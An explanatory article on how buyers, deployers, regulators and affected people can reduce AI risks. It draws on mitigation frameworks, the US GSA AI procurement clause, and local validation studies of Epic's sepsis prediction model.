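# How buyers, regulators and affected people can reduce AI risks

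## Who besides the developer can reduce the risks of an AI system?

Usually, one company trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model, another turns it into a product, and an organisation buys and uses that product, affecting people who may never have heard of either company. The best-known advice on reducing AI risks is for the company that trains the model. The product maker, the buyer and the people affected can also reduce the risks, though what each can do varies greatly and researchers have paid it less attention.

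Many parties besides the developer can reduce the risks of an AI system. According to figures from the consultancy McKinsey, cited in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), 20% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2017, and 80% did in 2024. Most of those organisations will never train a large model.

Saeri and colleagues take their basic terms from the Society for Risk Analysis. They define a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" arising from the development, deployment or use of AI, and a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". This definition doesn't restrict who acts, so it includes both a filter that stops a model from answering dangerous requests and a nurse's decision to ignore a bad recommendation. It also includes actions that reduce the impact after something has gone wrong,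 such as an appeal that reverses a mistaken decision before it does its full damage.

### One triage tool, from laboratory to waiting room

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses software to help with triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. A nurse types a few lines about each patient, and the software proposes a priority from one to five. This invented example shows how the parties differ in what they can do to reduce risks.

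The software is built on a general-purpose model, an AI model that people can use for many different tasks. The company that built the model is the developer. It knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in its own tests. It can retrain the model, limit what customers may do with it, or withdraw it. It can also add safeguards, which are mitigations built into or around the model, such as refusals and filters. These changes can reach every product that depends on the model. But the developer does not normally see what happens to patients, so it has no record of whether the man whom the software ranked fourth was having a heart attack.

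The adapter is the company that turned the model into a triage product. It wrote the model's instructions, perhaps trained the model further on old case notes, and set the threshold for "urgent". It can change any of this or switch to another developer's model. It usually knows little about how the developer trained the original model.

The hospital is both the buyer and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work. As the buyer, it can set terms, but it sees only what the supplier agrees to show. Its position is strongest before it signs, when it can still ask for evidence or choose another supplier. As the deployer, it decides which staff rely on the tool, for which patients, and how easily a nurse can overrule it. It is also best placed to compare the software's recommendations with what later happened to patients.

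A regulator sees the information it can legally demand and what people report to it. It knows less than the hospital about any one patient, but it can compare many hospitals. Depending on its powers, it can order changes, impose fines or stop a use of the system. More than one regulator may have authority over a triage tool, because the tool raises issues of medical safety, personal data and discrimination.

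Affected people are all those whom the system's outputs or operation affect, whether or not they use it. Only the patient knows how bad her pain is, though she may be unaware that software ranked her. She cannot alter the tool, but she can ask for a review, complain, go to court, or join with other patients who had the same experience.

Suppose the tool ranks patients who speak little of the local language too low, because the nurse's notes on them are short and the model treats a short note as a sign of a mild condition. The developer's general tests would probably miss this, and the adapter would find it only if its test cases included such notes. The buyer could have asked for accuracy figures broken down by patients' language, and the deployer could check rankings against outcomes after a few months of use. A regulator might notice similar complaints from four hospitals. A patient could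 know on the first night that nobody had understood her, without suspecting that software was involved.

The possible repairs are also spread across several parties. The adapter could rewrite the instructions, the developer could improve the model, or the hospital could bring in an interpreter before the nurse starts typing, which requires no change to the software. For a fault like this one, action downstream of the developer (later in the chain from model to affected person) may well be the quickest remedy. But if a stranger used the same underlying model to plan a cyberattack on a bank, the hospital would neither see it nor be able to stop it.

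### What the published frameworks recommend

Saeri and colleagues collected mitigations that governments, standards bodies and research organisations had proposed. They extracted 831 distinct mitigations from 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, each with a structured list of measures. They then grouped similar measures, tested the grouping on further documents and revised it, ending with four categories and 23 subcategories.

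| Category | Examples of what it covers | Mitigations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | Testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | Risk management, board oversight, whistleblower protection | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | Documentation, incident reporting, user rights and recourse | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | Protection of model files, alignment, content filters | 101 | 12% |
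| Unclassified | "Safety culture", "avoiding hype" | 16 | 2% |

User rights and recourse is the subcategory most relevant to an affected person such as a patient. Recourse is a way for that person to challenge a decision and have it put right. *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public guide to the collection, lists appeal processes, requests for an explanation and remediation among its examples. The subcategory holds 19 of the 831 mitigations, from only five of the 13 documents, while testing and auditing has 127 from 12 documents.

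Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a type of mitigation appears need not reflect how important or widely adopted it is, so the 19 is limited evidence of either. Model alignment, the work of getting a model to follow human values and intentions, has only nine mitigations, also from five documents, but that does not mean developers ignore it. The totals also depend heavily on which documents have long lists. A profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 entries and a British government paper on frontier AI supplied 170, together 45% of the collection.

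The researchers tried sorting the 831 mitigations by who carries them out, but chose a different structure because it fitted more of the entries. Measures for buyers are therefore under other headings. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's July 2025 draft of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* mentions an update to the checks that an organisation makes when buying generative AI, which the team filed under risk management. Readers cannot tell from the published categories how many of the 831 a hospital could carry out, and the figure of 19 is not a count of what people other than developers can do.

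The researchers say that regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities received "comparatively less attention" in these documents. I think this is true of the documents, but the way the team chose them largely explains why.

They started from documents they already knew, followed the references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations in the field. They did not search systematically, and they left out mitigations specific to particular sectors or uses. Eight of the 13 titles refer to "frontier", "general-purpose" or "generative" AI, or to AGI (artificial general intelligence). This selection method was unlikely to include a hospital's purchasing guide or a patient complaints procedure.

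*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. Three stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits of a model before release, and risk assessments before release. The audits and assessments happen before a buyer such as a hospital starts using the tool. But people other than the developer can still help, since outside auditors carry out the audits and anyone who sees an incident can report it.

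The mapping is good evidence of what a prominent group of documents contains, but only weak evidence that nobody has worked out what buyers or patients can do. The July 2025 draft includes, as an open research question, how the actions of these other parties "reinforce, substitute, or undermine" what others do.

### Whom experts hold responsible

An overlapping team has since asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks and who ought to act on them (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees its own anonymous results between rounds. The experts gave ratings and optional reasons in September 2025, and could revise their ratings in October and again in November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks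 they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the panel rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on vulnerability and on responsibility. Vulnerability combined exposure (how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it) with sensitivity (how much the actor would suffer if the hazard occurred). Responsibility covered obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm).

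Survey respondents gave the highest vulnerability ratings to users and "affected stakeholders", the survey's term for those whom AI affects indirectly, with medians of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. General-purpose developers and specialised developers (roughly the adapters in the triage example) typically had medians of 3 to 4. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, had a median of 2 for most risks.

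The responsibility ratings were nearly the reverse. General-purpose developers received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received 4 to 5 for most. Affected stakeholders received 2 to 3. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks, which corresponds to 3 or 4 on the scale. They describe users' responsibility inconsistently, as "at most 'moderate'" in the results and moderate to high in the discussion. They also describe infrastructure providers' responsibility as comparatively low in one place and moderate to high in another. One panellist gave specialised developers the same top rating as general-purpose developers because both decide a system's design and default settings.

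In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, concludes that laws and treaties may become necessary because the parties best placed to reduce the risks are not the ones most likely to suffer from them. Saeri and colleagues want developers and governance actors to keep primary responsibility and everyone else to add further layers of defence. They also argue that action by deployers or users would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms, though the panel did not rate this claim.

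These ratings are all expert judgements. The researchers did not ask which mitigations work, so a high responsibility score is not evidence that an actor's efforts succeed. Among the panel members who gave an employer, 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a large organisation of the kind that buys AI, funded the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers state that it did not influence the data or the analysis.

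The experts agreed most about the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". On responsibility, too, they disagreed more about the middle of the scale, where deployers often fall. Some of their written comments differed widely. One expert would hold users more responsible than general-purpose developers for discrimination, arguing that a general-purpose tool, like a knife, can't be made harmless and stay useful. Another argued that specialised developers often just switch on the bias detection that a cloud platform offers and trust it, so the platform's prices and performance strongly influence how much checking takes place.

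A more serious problem is that the responsibility score combines whether someone should reduce a risk with whether they can, so it doesn't separately measure what a hospital or a patient is able to do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only about responsibility as a whole. One panellist wrote that affected stakeholders lack the agency and leverage to reduce risk, and that assigning them responsibility would misplace accountability. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. A patient's complaint may be what brings a triage tool's mistake to light, even if it would be quite wrong to make her responsible for catching it.

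The survey also has no category for buyers. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, defines a deployer as an entity that implements AI in products or services, either for use inside an organisation or for customers and the public. This covers both a hospital that runs a triage tool and a company that sells an AI service to millions of people. The definition does not distinguish the hospital's power over its own wards from its power, as a buyer, over a supplier that wants the contract.

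## What can a large buyer require of an AI supplier?

After signing a contract, a buyer can insist only on what the contract or the law gives it, so large buyers try to secure in advance the information and powers they may need later. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that federal agencies use to buy goods and services, has put many such requirements into one clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. It took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), described an early draft as the most comprehensive attempt yet to define federal contractors' duties when they use AI.

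The clause covers purchases in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, is a material feature of the product and receives or produces government data. These include chatbots, AI agents and document tools with an LLM inside, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause does not apply if the supplier uses LLMs only in its own internal systems. It would cover a triage tool that uses an LLM to read nurses' notes if a federal hospital bought the tool through GSA. It would not cover a face-recognition system or a triage score from a simpler statistical model, though either could seriously harm someone.

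GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own codified regulations. The clause is therefore policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule after more public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

### Before signing

The buyer first has to decide whether it needs AI at all. The UK government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* includes "You use the right tool for the job" among its ten principles, and the AI Playbook that replaced the framework in 2025 keeps it. In the triage example, an interpreter on the night shift might help patients who speak little of the local language more than new software would. Deciding against a purchase is the only step that needs no cooperation from a supplier. It prevents every harm the product could have caused, though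 the buyer also gives up any benefits.

US agencies must write down part of this reasoning. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. The agency has to state the system's purpose and expected benefit. It needs information from the supplier to complete the assessment, and GSA's March 2026 draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, required suppliers to provide it.

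The next step is to check the supplier. The March draft listed useful things to ask for: how the supplier tested the system, the system's known biases and limitations, its performance figures, and a system card, which is a developer's account of a model's abilities, tests and risks. Asking for these can stop a buyer from choosing a product that the supplier already knows is weak on the kinds of cases the buyer handles. But the draft asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so it did not require anyone to run new tests. A supplier that has never compared its system's accuracy across patients' languages can truthfully answer that it knows of no difference.

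### What the contract can fix

Some contract terms protect information. The March draft prohibited suppliers from using government data to train or improve models for other customers. Will reports that, under the final clause, companies that provide hosting, technical support or security may have access to the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Such terms can prevent patients' records from being leaked or reused for another purpose, but they don't make a recommendation more accurate.

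A large buyer can also require that its contract override the supplier's standard terms, which users often accept by clicking a button and which the supplier may reserve the right to change. Otherwise, a buyer could negotiate a right to test the product and then lose it when an employee clicks "accept" on an update. According to Wiley Rein, the GSA clause takes precedence over any conflicting supplier policy, terms of service or click-through agreement.

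The company that signs the contract may not control the model. In the triage example, the hospital has a contract with the adapter but may have none with the developer. GSA therefore requires its direct supplier to pass duties down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data as part of the purchase. The supplier must use "best efforts" to vet them, and must provide its subcontracts, the subcontractors' written statements and records of its own checks as evidence that it has complied. Passing duties down can prevent cases where the company that caused a fault owes the buyer nothing. Written statements are fairly weak evidence, however, because a subcontractor may be wrong about its own system.

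The supplier must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. This lets an agency limit the damage from, for example, misuse of its data. It won't necessarily reveal bad recommendations, because the triage tool could rank patients wrongly without the supplier violating any term. The March draft separately required the supplier to report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours and give daily updates until it had resolved them.

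### Tests, monitoring and changes

A buyer can require acceptance tests before it starts to rely on the product. Under the GSA clause, the government may run its own automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) on the system as its staff will use it, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Zava (2026), who writes about how organisations run AI, recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that buyers try out this right during a pilot. Zava points out that a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the purchased service behaves, because the adapter's instructions, filters and document search can all change the result.

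The right to test is the part of the clause most likely to catch the triage tool's mistake with short notes, because the hospital could include such notes in its test cases. The March draft also let the government keep its test cases secret, which makes it harder for a supplier to tune a product to the test. But a right to test prevents harm only if the buyer uses it, which requires test cases and someone to judge the answers.

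Once the system is in use, the buyer needs records. For systems that work in several steps, such as AI agents, the supplier must provide a summary of the recorded actions, which model handled the request, what sources the system retrieved and which people had access. A reviewer could use this to trace a wrong answer to an outdated document and have the document removed before it misled anyone else. The duty covers only steps the system performs and records. The clause also includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

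Suppliers change models after purchase, sometimes without changing the name. Under the GSA clause, the supplier has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that substantially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the output less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what negative effects the supplier found. This can keep an agency from relying for months on tests of an earlier version.

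The seven days begin when the supplier identifies the change, as Zava notes, so the new version may already be in use. If the supplier never notices that an update has made the triage tool worse for one group of patients, it has nothing to report. Buyers therefore still need to repeat their own tests.

When a supplier plans to replace a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The hospital could run the same cases through both and find a new fault before it affected any patients. But a supplier that adapts another developer's model can't offer the old version for longer than the developer keeps it running. If another company controls the retirement date, the supplier only has to pass on notice of the retirement within five business days and make best efforts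 to arrange access to the successor.

That exception could cover many products, because adapters often rent a developer's model. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told its customers on September 30, 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30. That gave them 61 days to move, enough time for a 30-day comparison if the adapter passes on the news promptly.

### Suspension and exit

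GSA's clause lets the government suspend use of the LLM at any time, without first having to prove a breach of contract. Suspension limits how many people a fault can affect while somebody investigates, though it doesn't fix the fault. The agency also needs another way to do the work. A hospital that has cut its triage staff, for example, may find it hard to use a right to suspend the software.

If the government ends the contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier may have to pay towards the cost of removing the system. The clause caps this payment at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the supplier would owe at most $500,000, and the public would pay any remaining removal cost. The cap does not apply to compensation for a patient whom the tool has harmed.

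When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the government's data and anything it built specially for the government, including fine-tuned models (models trained further on the buyer's material), search indexes and backups. It must then document the deletion. Deleting only the original files would leave a risk, because a model trained on patients' notes can sometimes reproduce parts of them. The March draft added a duty to let agencies export their data in open formats, which makes it easier to leave a supplier whose product has become unsafe.

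### How the clause changed between drafts

GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It followed with an informal draft in March and an official request for comments on June 17. In that request, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it wanted feedback before deciding how to proceed. It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline.

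| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI in general | LLMs that process government data, but not those embedded in common products such as word processors | LLMs that are a material feature, including those in document and productivity tools |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Screening of foreign ownership according to risk | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
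| Other companies in the chain | Direct supplier answers for all of them | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties apply to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | "Unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
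| Cost of removal | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Cap | Cap of 25% of the order |

The March draft also gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under that licence, the system could not refuse requests because of the supplier's own "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts concluded that this overrode suppliers' safety policies. GSA published the draft soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar wording.

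Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the broad licence was gone by June. Neither Will's report on the final clause nor Zava's analysis mentions the licence or the ban on refusals, which suggests that they did not return, though neither account reproduces the full text. The licence's removal matters because the clause still overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it. If the government has no right to unrestricted use, a developer's ban on a particular use doesn't conflict with the clause merely by being a restriction.

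Industry objected most clearly to duties that companies could not carry out. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the data company Palantir argued that a platform provider should not be responsible for another company's model. The chip maker Nvidia warned that the June rules would exclude open-weight models from federal contracts. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such a model, so its publisher may never see government data or know that an agency uses the model.

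GSA accepted much of this. Nvidia had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely follows this principle. Direct suppliers no longer have to pass on the foreign-control rules for models whose code, parameters and training data are all public. The exception does not cover models for which only the parameters are public.

The change seems reasonable for data protection, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it. It is less reassuring about faults in the model, because a developer whose only role is to publish the model won't have to tell the agency when someone discovers a weakness. Whoever adapts the model has to look out for such news.

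Civil society groups worried instead about political misuse. The "unbiased AI principles" come from a 2025 executive order, and the March draft listed diversity, equity and inclusion among the "ideological dogmas" that a system must not favour. The final clause drops most of this wording, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but fears that officials could label whatever they dislike as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter final clause leaves less room for such misuse.

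A weakness of strong buyers' rights is that officials who can test a system by secret criteria and suspend it at any time can do so whether they are worried about patients' safety or about a model's politics. A buyer could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons whenever it suspends a product.

### Terms from other public buyers

Memorandum M-25-22, a companion to M-25-21, directs US agencies that buy AI to protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier and arrange for continued testing. The law firm Bradley (2026) sees the GSA clause as part of a wider move, because the memorandum directs all agencies towards similar requirements. Both memoranda bind agencies, so their requirements apply to a supplier only once they are written into its contract. A standard clause saves each agency from negotiating its own wording.

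The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI are voluntary. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The full set follows the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It also requires the supplier to help a public body explain an individual decision to the person concerned, which could let that person spot a factual error and contest it. The GSA clause, by contrast, mainly covers the government's own data and the model's behaviour. However, the EU clauses leave liability, payment and intellectual property to the main contract, so a buyer that attaches them still has to negotiate some of the hardest terms.

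American cities have pooled their efforts through the GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023. The coalition publishes free templates for local governments, including a supplier agreement and an "AI FactSheet". Suppliers use the FactSheet to describe a system's training data, test results, known biases and the conditions in which it performs badly. A small city with no AI specialist can ask the same questions as a large one, and suppliers have more reason to prepare good answers if many customers ask for them. But the templates don give a city the power to make a supplier sign, and someone still has to understand the answers.

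### Private buyers, certificates and insurance

Private companies can use most of the same steps. Zava would copy the structure of GSA's clause into a private contract, without assuming that the buyer has GSA's bargaining power. Before signing, it would ask to check that each right works in practice by calling the replacement model, running a test on the live service, and looking at a sample deletion record.

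Many companies also send suppliers a questionnaire or ask for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* include ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards model providers should align with.

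A buyer can easily ask for a certificate of the supplier's management system, which can help rule out suppliers that have no process for dealing with faults. But the certificate's auditor doesn't measure whether a triage tool ranks patients correctly, and a well-run company can still sell a product that is wrong for a particular hospital. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so the buyer should check that it includes the product being bought.

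Liability terms determine who pays when something goes wrong. Software suppliers' standard contracts commonly exclude any promise that the output is accurate and limit damages to about a year's fees. A hospital that pays $100,000 a year for a triage tool could recover only about that much from the supplier, even if a single injury cost several million dollars. A higher limit gives the supplier a financial reason to prevent faults, but only if the supplier can pay, so large buyers often ask for proof of insurance.

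Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A supplier whose policy has such an exclusion may promise to cover a customer's losses without having insurance to pay for them. Buyers should check the exclusions as well as the amount of cover, both in the supplier's policy and in their own.

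Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and examines a model before agreeing to cover it. Such checks could earn careful suppliers cheaper or wider cover. Excluding AI failures from a policy is a cruder form of pressure. It may make a company more cautious, because the company then bears the whole loss, but it may also leave an injured person with nobody able to pay. Insurers have only a short history of AI claims, so a low premium is not yet good evidence that a product is safe.

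### Why a small buyer gets less

Baker Botts give the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft would have made the company responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every term. The department was too large a customer to refuse, but the company had only a click-through contract with the provider, which was too large for it to negotiate with.

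A hospital or small town buying AI is in much the same position as that company. Negotiating a special term costs the supplier about as much for a small customer as for a large one, but losing the small customer costs it far less. Keeping an old model running for one customer can also be expensive when thousands of others share the same service. The supplier will therefore usually let a small buyer go rather than agree to special terms.

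GSA can change many contracts at once by sending the same amendment to companies across its main purchasing programme. According to Bradley, companies have 60 days to raise objections before they accept. A company that refuses may risk all its sales through the programme, not only its AI sales. Even so, GSA had to compromise. Some technology companies warned that they might sell to the government by other routes, and several duties in the final clause require only "reasonable" or "best" efforts. The federal government couldn't get an unconditional promise of access to a replacement model, so a single hospital is unlikely to get one.

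Small buyers can gain some bargaining power by acting together. Several hospitals could buy through one contract, or adopt the same questionnaire and refuse products whose suppliers won't answer it. Small buyers may also benefit from what larger customers obtain. Once a supplier has built a way for the government to test its live system, it could offer the same testing to every customer at little extra cost, though it might instead limit it to a government edition.

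A small buyer doesn't need the supplier's agreement to test the product on its own cases during a trial, choose a short contract, or keep a way of working that doesn't depend on the software. Zava suggests listing every model that the organisation's products depend on and looking up each one's retirement date. A small hospital could do that in an afternoon if the adapter will say which model it uses.

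## Do buyers test what they buy, and does testing catch failures?

A contract can give a hospital the right to test a product, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does the testing. Local validation means testing a system on the deployer's own cases before relying on it. Even good test results from the supplier can't replace a local test, because the share of a tool's alerts that are correct depends partly on the share of patients who are ill, which can differ between hospitals.

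Suppose a supplier correctly reports that its tool catches 80% of the patients who have an illness and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. At a hospital where one patient in ten is ill, the tool flags 80 of the 100 ill patients in every 1,000 and 90 of the other 900, so 80 of its 170 alerts are right, or about 47%. At a hospital where one patient in fifty is ill, it flags 16 of the 20 ill patients in every 1,000 and 98 of the other 980, so only 16 of its 114 alerts are right, or about 14%. The supplier's two figures are true at both hospitals, but nurses at the second may soon stop taking the alerts seriously because most are false alarms.

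A hospital that knows how common the illness is could do this calculation without testing the tool. But it would have to assume that the tool catches 80% of the hospital's patients with the illness and wrongly flags 10% of patients without it. Those rates can differ between hospitals, as researchers found with a widely used tool for predicting sepsis.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment but is often hard for doctors to recognise. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly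 chosen patient who doesn't, so random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in June 2021. The model had an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. An alert could have helped most when staff had not promptly given a patient antibiotics, but the model flagged only 183 such sepsis cases.

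The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers counted different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore score well by recognising patients doctors already suspected had sepsis. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he thought its definition was of little use to a hospital.

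Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had used a different definition of sepsis, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The first objection is reasonable, but it is also a reason to test the model at each hospital. If a model needs adjusting to each hospital, a hospital can't know from the supplier's published accuracy how well the model will work on its own patients.

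Later tests of the same model also found that it performed poorly. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, and that its median advance warning was zero minutes.

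Epic released a second version in 2022 that adopted an international definition of sepsis. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The published criticism may have influenced these changes, but Epic said it had begun developing the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

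The new version performed better than the old one at every site in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

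The model's performance varied widely between sites, and a site's sepsis rate would have been a poor guide to it. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of visits analysed involved sepsis, and 13% of alerts were correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of visits involved sepsis. A lower rate usually means a smaller share of correct alerts, but 20% of MetroHealth's were correct. The model wrongly flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 17% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that it works better on infections that begin outside hospital, and less well at specialist centres with more complex patients.

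The hospitals also needed different alert thresholds to catch 60% of cases: a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. A single accuracy figure also wouldn't show that 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the study's criteria within the first hour, when Epic advises against relying on scores if the patient has no blood count result yet.

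All four health systems had trained the model on their own records, so the study doesn't show how the model would perform at a hospital that skips that step. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. Local validation can show that alerts are usually right without showing that patients benefit from them.

Buyers may not act on a failure even after a test finds it. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first. Some may have adjusted it successfully to their own patients, and Wong and colleagues don't explain why the others kept it.

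One test before launch isn't enough either, because a hospital's patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients triggering a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not check how many alerts were correct, but nurses at Michigan had complained more than a year before the formal validation was published, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

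### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% checked most or all of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% checked them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

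The 2024 survey found more testing. According to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias. On their slightly different calculation, the 2023 figures were 63% and 44%. The gaps between kinds of hospital were wide in 2024:

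| Hospitals using predictive AI | Checked accuracy | Checked bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Customers of the largest records supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other records suppliers | 52% | 45% | 49% |

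Independent hospitals did not share in the improvement, with 44% checking accuracy in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Nong notes that hospitals with little money often buy standard products, which the supplier may have designed for very different patients. So the hospitals with the most reason to doubt a supplier's figures are among the least likely to check them.

In 2024, another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. The survey goes to chief executives, who pass it to whoever knows most about the hospital's health technology. If that person doesn't know whether a test took place, any results probably have little influence on how staff use the tool.

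These figures may be too favourable. About half of the hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the answers by size, location and other characteristics, but hospitals that test may have been more willing to reply. The survey also counts any evaluation on the hospital's or health system's data, whether it covered 50 patients or 50,000. It has no questions about what the hospital found or whether it changed anything afterwards, so it can't show how often testing catches a failure.

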